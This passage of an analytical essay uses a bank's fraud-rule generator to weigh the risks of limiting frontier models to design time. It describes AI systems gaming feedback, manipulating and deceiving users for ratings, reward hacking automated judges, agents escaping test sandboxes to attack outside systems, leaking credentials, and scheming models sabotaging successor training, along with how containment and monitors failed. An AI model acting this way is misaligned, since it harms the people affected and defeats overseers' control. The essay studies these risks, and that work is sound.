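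Trooskens and colleagues themselves expect regular rewriting. When accuracy falls, they want to find the code responsible and have the model regenerate only that part, continuously using measurements from live use to guide the changes. Smaller changes are easier to review at the gate, but they also lower *c*, which shortens the best interval between rewrites.

### When replanning becomes control

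In *model predictive control*, a method control engineers use in chemical plants and vehicles, planning and live operation are the same thing. A computer measures the system's current state, works out the best sequence of actions for the next stretch of time, and carries out only the first action before measuring and planning again. A single plan can't adjust to events after the computer makes it, but the series of plans does, because each one starts from a new measurement. A planner that re-solves its problem at every step is therefore a feedback controller.

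Suppose an uncharted current pushes a ship one metre sideways every minute. If the autopilot sets a course once and holds it for ten minutes, the ship ends up ten metres off. If it measures and corrects the error every *k* minutes, the ship strays up to *k* metres.

A rule set is the same sort of plan. Drift corresponds to the current, and the time between rewrites corresponds to *k*. If the generator wrote new rules after every payment, each version would handle only one payment, and the generator would be controlling payments through short-lived programs. No particular interval marks the point where writing rules becomes control, because a bank that rewrites its rules once a year already has a controller, though a slower one than a bank that rewrites them every hour.

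Software engineers call a program that adjusts itself in this way a *self-adaptive system*. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, divide it into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which monitors the managed system, analyses the situation, plans a change and executes it. At the bank, the rule set is the managed system, and the generator is part of the managing system.

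Li and colleagues say that engineers have mostly used language models at design time, and they describe what has to change for the same methods to work at run time. The objective changes from building or extending a system to adjusting one that is already operating, and the model works from current operational data instead of historical data and expert knowledge. People also play a smaller role, because timely decisions require the model to act more autonomously. Li and colleagues treat these differences as gaps for researchers to close, but a bank that relies on design-time confinement depends on them as safeguards, and each one weakens as the artifact is rewritten more often.

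Their roadmap also includes more ambitious steps, such as letting a model that finds the existing components inadequate search online for new interfaces and add them to the system's options. If a generator did this, affordances would increase between versions without anyone at the bank deciding to grant them. Li and colleagues do note that people can catch a model's false statements by checking its work at design time, and that the problem needs more rigorous attention when a model produces final results at run time.

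### What still separates rewriting from judging

A generator that rewrites the rules, however often, acts later than a model that judges payments. The judge in SR-Fraud answered within seconds, but a generator can respond to a payment only after the bank has passed on the information, the generator has written new rules and those rules have cleared the checks. Even if it rewrote the rules after every payment, it could influence only the next one. This limit would disappear if the bank showed it each payment first and asked for a rule to cover it, because the rule would then be a verdict on that payment.

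The generator also has narrower inputs and outputs. SR-Fraud's judge saw each payment and the customer's recent history, whereas the eBay models saw only a summary of the old detector. SR-Fraud's weekly loop admitted at most five new rules at a time. Five rules a week can convey very little, but five every 24 minutes would be about 2,000 a week, enough to single out individual customers. A bank that wants to limit how much the generator can convey should therefore cap changes per month as well as per version.

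Finally, the bank can test each version and reject a bad rule set before it affects customers, whereas it has only a second or two to overrule a model judging a live payment. How much the testing catches depends on the time available. In Trooskens and colleagues' function-calling test, 4% of programs failed the accuracy check. At that rate, about two of the 59 daily versions would fail. But that check requires known correct answers, which the bank doesn't yet have for fresh fraud.

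Reviewers also can't rely fully on what they learned from the previous version. Ozechi compared explanations made for an old model with the behaviour of its replacement, and found that they were still informative but consistently less faithful than new ones.

The gate looks like the most valuable of these separations because it is the only one that lets a person reject a version. It is also the most exposed to cost pressure, because review accounts for nearly all of a version's cost.

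### Keeping the interval long

The simplest way to slow the decay is to have an ordinary algorithm update the numbers in the rules without changing their wording. In CLIPPER, for example, each rule's vote comes from a formula, so a program could recalculate the votes every night from newly labelled payments without calling a language model. If this cut *a* from 4 to 1, the best interval with a $200 review would double to 20 days.

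Dasari's results support this in a simple setting. Across 3,933 simulated runs with a linear classifier, the retraining schedule made almost no difference when the model also received a small update after every case. On synthetic data, a model that received only these updates reached 77.4% accuracy after the drift, against 77.1% when scheduled retraining was added. Without the updates, a model that was never retrained reached 50.5%, and one retrained on a fixed schedule reached 65.8%. However, every correct answer arrived immediately in these runs, unlike in fraud detection.

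Continuous updating worked badly with the delayed labels at BPCE. The best model that learned from one case at a time averaged 14.23, compared with 19.92 for the frozen XGBoost. Monthly retraining on three months of stored data did better. For the decision tree, this meant that an ordinary algorithm rewrote the whole readable artifact every month. A bank with enough data could do the same and call its generator only when the rules need a signal nobody has thought of, such as one for a new type of attack.

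Rules can also refer to quantities that a program keeps up to date. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) describes a model whose inputs include recent fraud rates, recalculated over a sliding window of time. A rule that blocks payments to any merchant with a high recent fraud rate will apply to different merchants as the fraud moves, without anyone rewriting it.

Another option is to rewrite only when an alarm shows that something has changed. The evidence on alarms is mixed:

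- In malware detection, *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) reports that retraining on an alarm needed far fewer retrainings than a fixed schedule and reduced performance by only 2.3% on average.
- *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) finds similar accuracy with either approach. Its alarm watches how recent files cluster, so it doesn't have to wait for labels.
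- In a synthetic test, *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) got a better trade-off between error and number of retrainings by responding to observed errors.
- Dasari found the opposite for frozen models with a limited number of retrainings. A fixed schedule beat both kinds of alarm by 9 to 16 percentage points under sudden or gradual drift, and alarms had a slight edge only when conditions switched back and forth.

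The difference probably comes from how clearly the change shows up in the data. One of Dasari's alarms spent most of its retrainings on random noise before the drift began. Slow deployment raised its accuracy after a sudden change from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the wait stopped it from reacting to every fluctuation. Fraud data is also noisy. On the public card payments, the other alarm used up its whole allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. Regol and colleagues add that alarms retrain far too often when retraining is expensive, because they don't account for its cost.

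A slow review may therefore do some good by itself. If a bank uses an alarm, ordinary code should decide when it goes off, because a generator that could call for its own next version would be choosing the regeneration interval.

The bank can also go back to an old version. In March 2022 the XGBoost model frozen since November outscored the one retrained on recent data, which Amekoe and colleagues take as a sign that some kinds of fraud return. An ordinary program could keep every approved rule set, test them all on the latest labelled payments and switch to whichever does best. Switching needs neither the generator nor another two hours of an analyst's time, because the rules have already been reviewed. But the frozen model did worse in each of the other months after January, so an old version is better as a backup than as the default.

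The bank can also set a minimum interval between rewrites and accept the extra loss. If each version costs $2 and the cheapest interval is one day, rewriting every two days costs $5 a day instead of $4, and rewriting every ten days costs $20.20 a day. Whether the extra cost is worth paying depends partly on whether frequent feedback gives the generator a reason to influence the payments it writes rules for.

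## Does feedback between rounds give the model a reason to change the world it writes for?

A bank's fraud rules affect the payments its generator receives next. Customers whose payments keep failing may move to another bank, and fraudsters look for whatever the rules miss. So a new version of the rules can get a better score because it classifies payments more accurately, or because earlier versions left it with payments that are easier to classify.

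*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines the second possibility. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learning algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A crash predictor trained in summer faces a shift when snow falls, but it didn't cause the snow. A system that warns drivers of collisions does cause a shift, because some of the crashes it predicts never happen, and preventing them is the system's purpose. The problem arises when an algorithm improves its score through a shift that nobody wanted.

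In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. If a news recommender is scored on how well it predicts clicks, and some readers are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive the rest away is present. An algorithm that never sees how its choices affect who comes back won't learn to do this, so the incentive stays hidden. A change in the training method could reveal it, but the recommender might still fail to pursue it because it can't work out which articles drive people away.

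### A wrong prediction that pays

Krueger and colleagues built a very small prediction problem to show how this happens. At each step the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, drawn from normal distributions with mean zero. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for both is 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but it drops to zero for the next step whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂.

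If σ² = 1, a learner that predicts zero for both has an expected loss of 1 + 1 = 2 at every step. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to its loss on y₂, but y₁ is then always zero and adds no loss, so its expected loss is about 1.25. The bad prediction raises the loss in the current step and lowers it in the next.

Plain training passes this test. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current step's loss, which the error on y₂ only increases, and it never credits that error for the gain at the next step.

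The researchers then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that selects among learners. It runs many learners, each in its own copy of the problem. After a fixed number of steps, it overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Because the data are noisy, some learners drift above 0.5 on y₂ by chance. They then have a low loss on y₁, and the outer loop copies them. With large populations the learners often failed the test, although the loss function and the inner training method had not changed. Larger populations and shorter intervals between selections both made failure more common, so a bank that rewrites its rules more often also gives selection more chances to have this effect.

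A second test replaces prediction with a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent that optimises only for the current reward should never cooperate, but under population-based training agents often did, even when selection happened after every step. In that case the outer loop wasn't looking ahead, and was probably picking up a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated and is receiving the extra point.

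The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop, only a record of past results. Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward that follows each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though this needed a specially chosen starting point.

### The news recommender, and a partial remedy

The researchers also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article on some topic raises their interest in it, and readers who like the top article come back more often, so some drift occurs even under plain training. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and readers' interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

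The extra drift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Below that, population-based training caused less drift than plain training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. This is one simulation with a small neural network, but it is a reason not to assume that stronger generators will act on the incentive as rarely as weak ones do.

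Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change it makes. In the two small tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training, although with ten learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation it made no significant difference to the drift. The researchers think the method doesn't suit that case because the copies diverge, and the best behaviour in one is no longer the best in another. A bank that rotated its generator among regions would probably have the same problem.

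### When repeated refitting settles down

Many organisations retrain without an outer loop. They fit a model to the latest data, deploy it, collect new data and fit again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this process settles. It calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome, and lists fraud detection as an example.

Suppose 8% of payments at one type of merchant would be fraudulent if the bank took no precautions. Each month the bank estimates the fraud rate from last month's payments and sets the strictness of its checks in proportion to that estimate. If the checks deter half a point of fraud for each point of estimated risk, the estimates run 8%, 4%, 6%, 5%, 5.5% and settle at about 5.3%. If they deter a full point, the estimates alternate between 8% and 0% indefinitely.

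In general, refitting converges to a single *performatively stable* model, one that refitting leaves unchanged, if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ is the least curvature of the loss function, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. In the merchant example γ and β are equal, so ε must be below one point of fraud per point of estimated risk. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who altered figures such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score from a credit-scoring model. Refitting settled within a few rounds when applicants could alter their figures only a little, but did not settle when they could alter them a lot.

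*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) relaxes the condition. It shows that a penalty on large predictions can make refitting settle however strong the model's influence is, provided that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. A penalty that halves every estimate turns the endless cycle 8, 0, 8, 0 into 8, 0, 4, 2, 3, which settles at about 2.7. That is half the true rate of 5.3, so the bank would have to correct for the penalty. Hardt also shows how to measure the influence from three successive versions of the model. In the run 8, 4, 6, the changes are −4 and +2. Their ratio, −0.5, means that each extra point of estimated risk drives away half a point of fraud. This method fails if fraud is also changing for other reasons, as it usually is.

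Refitting settles in a broader class of problems when each round also uses data from earlier rounds, as Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. If the bank averaged the last two months, the 8, 0, 8, 0 run would become 8, 0, 4, 6, 3, 3.5 and eventually settle at 4.

These theorems cover models whose parameters change smoothly, but a generator that rewrites a rule may drop a condition because of a handful of new cases. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that refitting is not guaranteed to converge if any of the original assumptions fails. The theory suggests what to watch for in a bank's rule sets, but it doesn't guarantee that they will settle.

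A model that has stopped changing under refitting may also not be the one with the best score. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose odds depend on the forecast. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, plus 0.2 percentage points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%, repeated refitting moves the forecast from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually to 75%, where it matches the coin's odds. But a forecast of 83% has a lower expected squared error (0.183 against 0.188), although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast scores better because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

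Refitting never finds the 83% forecast because each round treats the latest tosses as fixed, ignoring the forecast's effect on them. Running many forecasters, each with its own coin, and keeping those with the best scores would find it. The gap between the two forecasts reflects an incentive to influence the tosses, which population-based training can reveal.

### What the bank's version would look like

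A hypothetical bank has 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are hard to judge because they travel constantly or have irregular incomes. With accurate rules, the bank loses $25,000 a month to missed fraud and to sorting out wrongly blocked payments, and those 1,000 customers account for $15,000 of the loss. Harsher rules block so many of their payments that the monthly loss rises by $5,000, and all 1,000 leave.

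The harsh rules do worse if the bank scores each version on the month in which it ran ($30,000 against $25,000), but better if it scores each version on the *following* month's losses ($10,000 against $25,000). The score omits the fees that the 1,000 customers used to pay and any trouble they had finding another bank. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this pattern as a sampling feedback loop, in which decisions shrink a group until, in extreme cases, it disappears from the training data. Later versions of the rules would then be based on records that don't include these customers.

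The incentive in this example is present as soon as the bank picks that score, but for experience to reveal it, something must carry results from one round to the next. Training does this if a developer adjusts the generator according to how its rules turned out. Selection does it if the bank tries several versions of the rules on separate groups of customers and keeps the one with the lowest later losses, which is population-based training with rule sets in place of learners. Memory does it if the generator receives a file of earlier versions and their scores. The agent in Agentic-imodels had such a file, but the scores in it came from fixed datasets that the agent's programs couldn't alter.

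A generator with none of these lacks the outer loop. If it starts afresh each month with only the latest payments, its rules may still drive customers off, but nothing teaches it that doing so improves its results. Keeping old payments doesn't change this, and Khorsandi and colleagues' result suggests it may help the rules settle. The outer loop depends on whether the record links past versions of the rules to how well they did afterwards.

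This protection has one gap, because a frontier model might work out the shortcut from a prompt that asks for the lowest possible losses next month, whereas Krueger and colleagues' learners came across it by chance. The bank can instead ask for accuracy on payments that have already happened and score drafts by replaying those payments, as SR-Fraud's weekly loop does with candidate rules. A draft that has never run can't have changed those payments, so it gets no credit for driving anyone away. A rule that was already running when the payments came in may have shaped them, so a good score for that rule means less.

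### Evidence from language models

The relevant experiments show that each carrier can work, but most involve models that deal with users directly, and none involves a generator of fraud rules.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on memory. It tested seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each prompt contained a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, top models chose an action that had received good feedback before but hurt the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. Without the record, no model chose a harmful action in any case. The researchers wrote the records by hand to contain a misleading pattern, so the 60% measures how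 readily models follow such a pattern, not how often one arises.

They also ran a customer-service agent, built on an older open model, through 100 rounds with simulated users. It behaved safely until shortly before round 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began treating refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its behavior abruptly became unsafe at round 60. This is fairly close to the bank's problem, since the agent was changing the people who scored it. Telling models to treat memories as references and not as rules only reduced harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4% of cases.

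If the bank passes on only a short summary of the record, the feedback may influence the model less, though the model may also misread some summaries. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports that agents reliably use raw records of past attempts but often overlook or misinterpret condensed summaries.

Feedback has a stronger effect when the model is trained on it between rounds. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users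 much more likely to go ahead. It was changing what users did to get better ratings later. The researchers call this setup unrealistic.

Another of their results worries me less for its realism than for its implications about testing.

When only 2% of users in a therapy-like setting would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no marked change. A bank that checked its generator's rules on typical customers could similarly miss harm to a small group.

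Feedback can work through selection or stored text without any training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that picking the highest-scoring of several outputs can first improve and then reduce real quality when the score is imperfect. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised one pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred, while the system got no better at identifying defects. Both cases exploit errors in the scoring and don't involve changing the world. But the model's weights never changed in either case, so a bank can't rule out an outer loop by pointing out that its generator is frozen.

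### Breaking the loop

*MONA* (2025) describes a way to train a model without rewarding it for its later effects. The method rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, and ignores how later steps turn out. A bank could score each version on its own month and have an analyst estimate how many customers it will drive away. The harsh rules would then score worse on both measures.

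The second of Krueger and colleagues' tests shows how this can fail. Their agents optimised only the present reward, but the outer loop still revealed the longer-term incentive. A bank that scores rules month by month but renews whichever model had the lowest annual losses brings back the same feedback through its renewal decisions. It can hardly avoid this entirely, because it eventually has to drop rules that lose money. It can count the fees it loses when customers leave as losses, which removes the advantage of the harsh rules in the example, but this approach works only for side effects that somebody thought to count.

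## Does the danger move from deployment to development?

Using a frontier model only at design time changes what happens to a bank's customers, but the danger at earlier stages may stay the same or even grow. Those stages take place at both the AI company and the bank. The bank can decide how to score its generator, but it has no say in how the AI company trained and tested the model before selling access to it.

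### Two kinds of development

The *artifact's development* happens at the bank. The fraud team gives the model past payments, and perhaps also a command line and passwords for the test servers. The work ends when the bank approves a version of the rules. The *model's development* happens at the AI company, usually before the bank knows about the model. It covers training, safety testing and the staff's use of the model for their own work.

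Researchers call this last part *internal deployment*. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI testing group Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, think this leaves out too much, because a model can be on public sale and still do sensitive work inside the company. They count any model that does *privileged tasks* there, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. Their definition is more useful here, because the model that writes a bank's fraud rules may also be writing the code that trains its successor.

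The danger can also "move" to development merely because development accounts for a larger share of the harm. Suppose a model causes $10 million of expected harm a year, $6 million in live use and $4 million at the company that built it. If confinement prevents $5 million of the harm in live use, the total falls to $5 million and the company's share rises from 40% to 80%, although nothing at the company has changed. The danger moves in a stronger sense only if confinement makes development itself more dangerous. That could happen if the bank gave its generator more access because it "only writes rules", or if AI companies kept their strongest models to themselves.

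### Which risks shrink, stay or grow

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) explains why developing a model carries risks of its own. Testing a product before release works for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. But a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Someone can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or the model can pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly during training. The following comparison includes these risks and three more from the wider debate.

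| Risk | At the bank | At the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Shrinks | Unchanged while the public can buy access |
| Errors at scale | Stays, with errors that repeat | Unchanged |
| Theft of the model | Hardly arises, since the bank holds no copy | Unchanged |
| Misuse by insiders | Moves from the live system to the workshop | Grows if the strongest models stay inside |
| Unwanted action by the model | Shrinks on live payments, can grow in the workshop | Unchanged |
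| Faster AI research | Hardly arises | Unchanged, because the rule permits it |

When a rule set handles the payments, outsiders have fewer chances to slip instructions to the model. Text that a fraudster types into a payment's description may still reach the records the generator later studies, but it would have to influence a general rule and get past the bank's tests. Confinement does much less to stop a criminal who wants the model's help, because he can ask it for a malicious program and then run the program without the model, just as confinement requires. Stopping him requires limits on who may use the generator and what they may ask for.

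Stealing a model means copying its *weights*, the numbers that encode what it has learned. METR points out that training is harder to undo than use. A company can stop misuse by withdrawing a model from customers or its own staff, but once the weights exist, a thief can copy them even if nobody is using the model. Confinement therefore doesn't prevent theft, though it does little to make theft easier either. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026) judges that stealing a model in internal use is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and may be harder. The guide does expect thieves to take more interest in internal models if those become much more capable than public ones.

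They divide the other dangers of internal use into those from insiders and those from the models themselves, and assess each by means, motive and opportunity. Insiders at an AI company have unusually good means, because staff may work with *helpful-only* versions that lack the usual safety filters. A dishonest bank analyst has weaker means. He could have the generator write an exemption for a friend's shop, but it would sit in the rule set, where a colleague could find it.

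The bank's development environment deserves more attention than it usually gets as a place where the model itself could do harm. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes a case from ordinary software work. An engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a file containing an access token it needed. The same file held production passwords and credentials for two other company systems. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. The report comes from NordLayer, a security vendor with an interest in such stories, but the case is plausible without a hidden goal or clever escape. It also involves no live cases, so a bank in the same position would have complied with design-time confinement. The remedy is to give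 the generator only the credentials its task requires.

### The incidents of 2026

The better-known incidents happened in the model's own development or in tests of models.

| When | Phase | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| April to July (Anthropic disclosed it on July 30) | Security evaluations of Anthropic's models | Models entered the systems of three outside organisations |
| July | OpenAI's internal security evaluation | Agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's |
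| Summer (the UK's AI Security Institute reported it in August) | A government security evaluation | Agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations |
| September 20 | A training run at OpenAI | A model made unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. More than 700 agents took part, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI needed a week to realise that its agents were responsible. The agents also reached a system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) traces that system to the project behind the test the agents were taking, which suggests that they were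 still pursuing their assigned objective after leaving the test environment.

Anthropic's incidents had a different cause, if the testers are right. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents in tests overseen by Irregular, an Israeli security company. Irregular's chief executive said the company had failed to set up the isolation as intended, and that the models had not subverted it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that, for one evaluation, the engineers invented a company for the model to attack and later found that the name matched a real web domain. A model in that position may have believed it was doing what the test asked.

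The September incident is in some ways the most informative, although it did the least visible damage. During a training run, the model was given an ordinary research task, to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It failed and asked for more information, and along the way it made contact that its task did not authorise. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped about two and a half hours after that, because an automatic stop had not worked. OpenAI suspended this kind of training for 11 days and resumed it on October 1.

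Later reports show that the list above is incomplete. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, citing Channel NewsAsia, reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says show a loss of control. These are allegations, and the number depends on what the state counts as an incident.

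### What the incidents say about a model that writes rules

None of the four incidents in the table involved a finished product serving customers, so a ban on letting frontier models handle live cases would not have prevented any of them. This is the best evidence that confining these models to design time leaves a serious danger at the AI companies.

The four cases are much weaker evidence about the generator at the bank. In three of them, people had told the models to attack something, often with safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the Institute's agents had open internet access because staff wanted to see what they could do. Models that go too far when told to hack may behave quite differently when asked for a rule about shipping addresses. The September run is a closer comparison because its task had nothing to do with hacking, but it involved an agent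 in training searching for information, whereas CLIPPER's generator could only return a short function.

The concentration of incidents in testing also does not prove that testing is the most dangerous phase, because testers record what models do and look for misbehaviour. Companies can disclose only what they find, so a bank that never checks its generator's logs will have nothing to report.

The pattern of a model that keeps pursuing its assigned result by unauthorised means does carry over. The model METR tested also did this when it cheated for a higher score. A bank's generator could do the same on a smaller scale if it has a score to raise, a command line and a connection to other systems. The bank can remove the command line and the connection without losing much accuracy.

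### The AI company as the largest workshop

At the companies that build them, frontier models mostly write software that then runs on its own, such as training code, tests for other models and programs that generate data. Stix and colleagues cite a 2024 figure that Google used AI systems for more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

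The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of who decided what to build. Anthropic's index of AI-led research is meant to measure that more directly. In September the company said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. It added that people still supervised this work and that Anthropic had used its own models to make the ratings. Charnock and colleagues report another of the company's estimates, that staff using Mythos Preview were on average four times as productive. None of these figures shows that research as a whole is going four times as fast, because experiments still need computing time and somebody has to decide which ones are worth running.

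Under a strict reading, design-time confinement allows a frontier model to write the training code for its successor, since the model need not handle any live cases and the successor runs without it. It would also allow a company to automate all of AI research, provided that the models involved only wrote code and other text.

Drexler had described this possibility in 2019, when he argued that AI could speed up AI research without any agent improving itself. Specialised systems can take over research and development tasks one after another, including the tasks that produce the next systems. Each generation of tools then helps to build a better one, so improvement is recursive even though no single system has the job of making itself more powerful. People who expect a dangerous AI to rewrite its own code may therefore overlook this process.

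Drexler concluded, fairly optimistically, that people can guide and monitor this process from outside its central loop without slowing it down. But his argument is awkward for a proposal to make frontier models safer by reducing their agency, because if acceleration doesn't depend on agents, making the systems less agentic won't slow it. He also lists as a risk that automated development services could help people build dangerous agents.

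Mistakes and sabotage also last longer in AI development than at the bank. A bank that discovers a bad fraud rule can normally fix the problem by deleting it. Delaney and colleagues describe how a hostile employee or a misaligned model could tamper with the training data, tests or code for the next model. That model would then contain the flaw, and it might write training data for later models. Delaney and colleagues expect such effects to compound and to be hard to detect.

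Stix and colleagues add that a *scheming* model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers would reject, would gain access to more resources as the company gave it more of the research to do. No such case has been confirmed, but the access is real, and it is hard to check the work of a system that produces most of the code.

### Are a few workshops easier to supervise?

Moving the danger to development might be worthwhile if people can watch the model there. Suppose the bank handles a million payments a month and wants a person to spend one minute checking each of the model's decisions. If the model judges every payment, that takes 200,000 hours a year. If the model instead writes new rules once a month and takes 500 actions each time, such as running a test or editing a rule, a person can check a year's 6,000 actions in 100 hours.

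The same reasoning applies with more force to the AI companies, because there are so few of them. Outside evaluators can work inside these companies, but could never work inside every firm that uses a model. In November OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal systems, including unreleased models and training data. OpenAI also detects incidents faster than it did in July. It took a week to notice the Hugging Face attack, but its monitors flagged the September contact within 15 minutes. It has since built a control system that can halt a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

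Those numbers measure different things, since the 35 seconds start only after somebody has decided to stop, but they suggest that a company can learn quickly when all the activity is on its own machines. However, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain then that a model will behave as intended. So a model is easiest to watch during development, when its developers trust it least.

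Isolation has a poor record. After July, OpenAI cut the connections through which its models might reach the internet to the few it needed for purposes such as logging. It then had its own agents look for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every remaining service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Exame reports that researchers had given these agents code and hints, which an escaping model might not have. OpenAI fixed the problems before resuming training and now trains its frontier models without internet access. In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, still found several new vulnerabilities. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments.

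Monitoring also has gaps. Charnock and colleagues note that one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. They would therefore like companies to disclose what proportion of changes to their training code a human expert reviews. The same question is right for the bank, because its 100 hours of checking only help if somebody does them.

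If every firm uses a model to develop its own systems, development happens in many places. Ten thousand companies with a monthly rewrite each would need a million hours of checking a year, spread over ten thousand fraud teams and IT departments of very uneven quality. The argument that development is easier to supervise because it happens in few places works for the AI companies and a small number of supervised generators, but much less well for design-time use as an ordinary business practice.

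### The danger of a long gap

Another drawback of concentrating frontier models in a few supervised places is that the public would see less of them. Gaps between internal use and release already vary widely. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, while outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks. Anthropic staff used an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and the company announced the model on April 7 without offering it to the general public.

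*Beware delaying public deployment*, by a writer for the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), argues that a gap between internal use and public release can make matters worse. A company might use a model internally for AI research, and that model might build a stronger one. If the first model has bad goals, or serves the interests of a few people, it can pass those goals or loyalties on to the second. By the time the second model reaches public testing, the decisive mistake has already been made, and the model may be good enough at appearing safe to pass. Meanwhile, the public knows too little to react, a small group has capabilities that nobody else has, and outside researchers can't use the best models for safety work.

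The writer accepts that delaying release reduces the short-term risk that criminals or terrorists will misuse a model. Release also lets competitors use the model to speed up their own AI research, which the writer calls "plausibly the biggest downside" of publishing. The writer still tentatively concludes that companies shouldn't delay public deployment unless they also slow development and internal use.

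The effect on confinement depends on who is allowed to use the generator. If any bank can have a frontier model write its rules, the public still learns much about what the model can do, and the gap needn't grow. If only approved workshops may use it, everyone else sees only the artifacts, and a rule about shipping addresses is almost no evidence of whether the model that wrote it could also break into a bank.

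In a footnote, the writer goes further and suggests that companies should release models nearly able to automate AI research before using them for that research internally, so that the models work in lower-stakes settings first. Writing fraud rules for a bank under tight constraints would be a reasonable example. On this view, that is a good early use of a new model, and the AI company's own research should come later. Limiting a model to design time doesn't separate the two uses, since the model is writing things in both.

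### Do any rules reach a model that nobody has deployed?

METR notes that researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. Rules for AI have also begun to cover work done before release, mostly by requiring companies to describe what they do.

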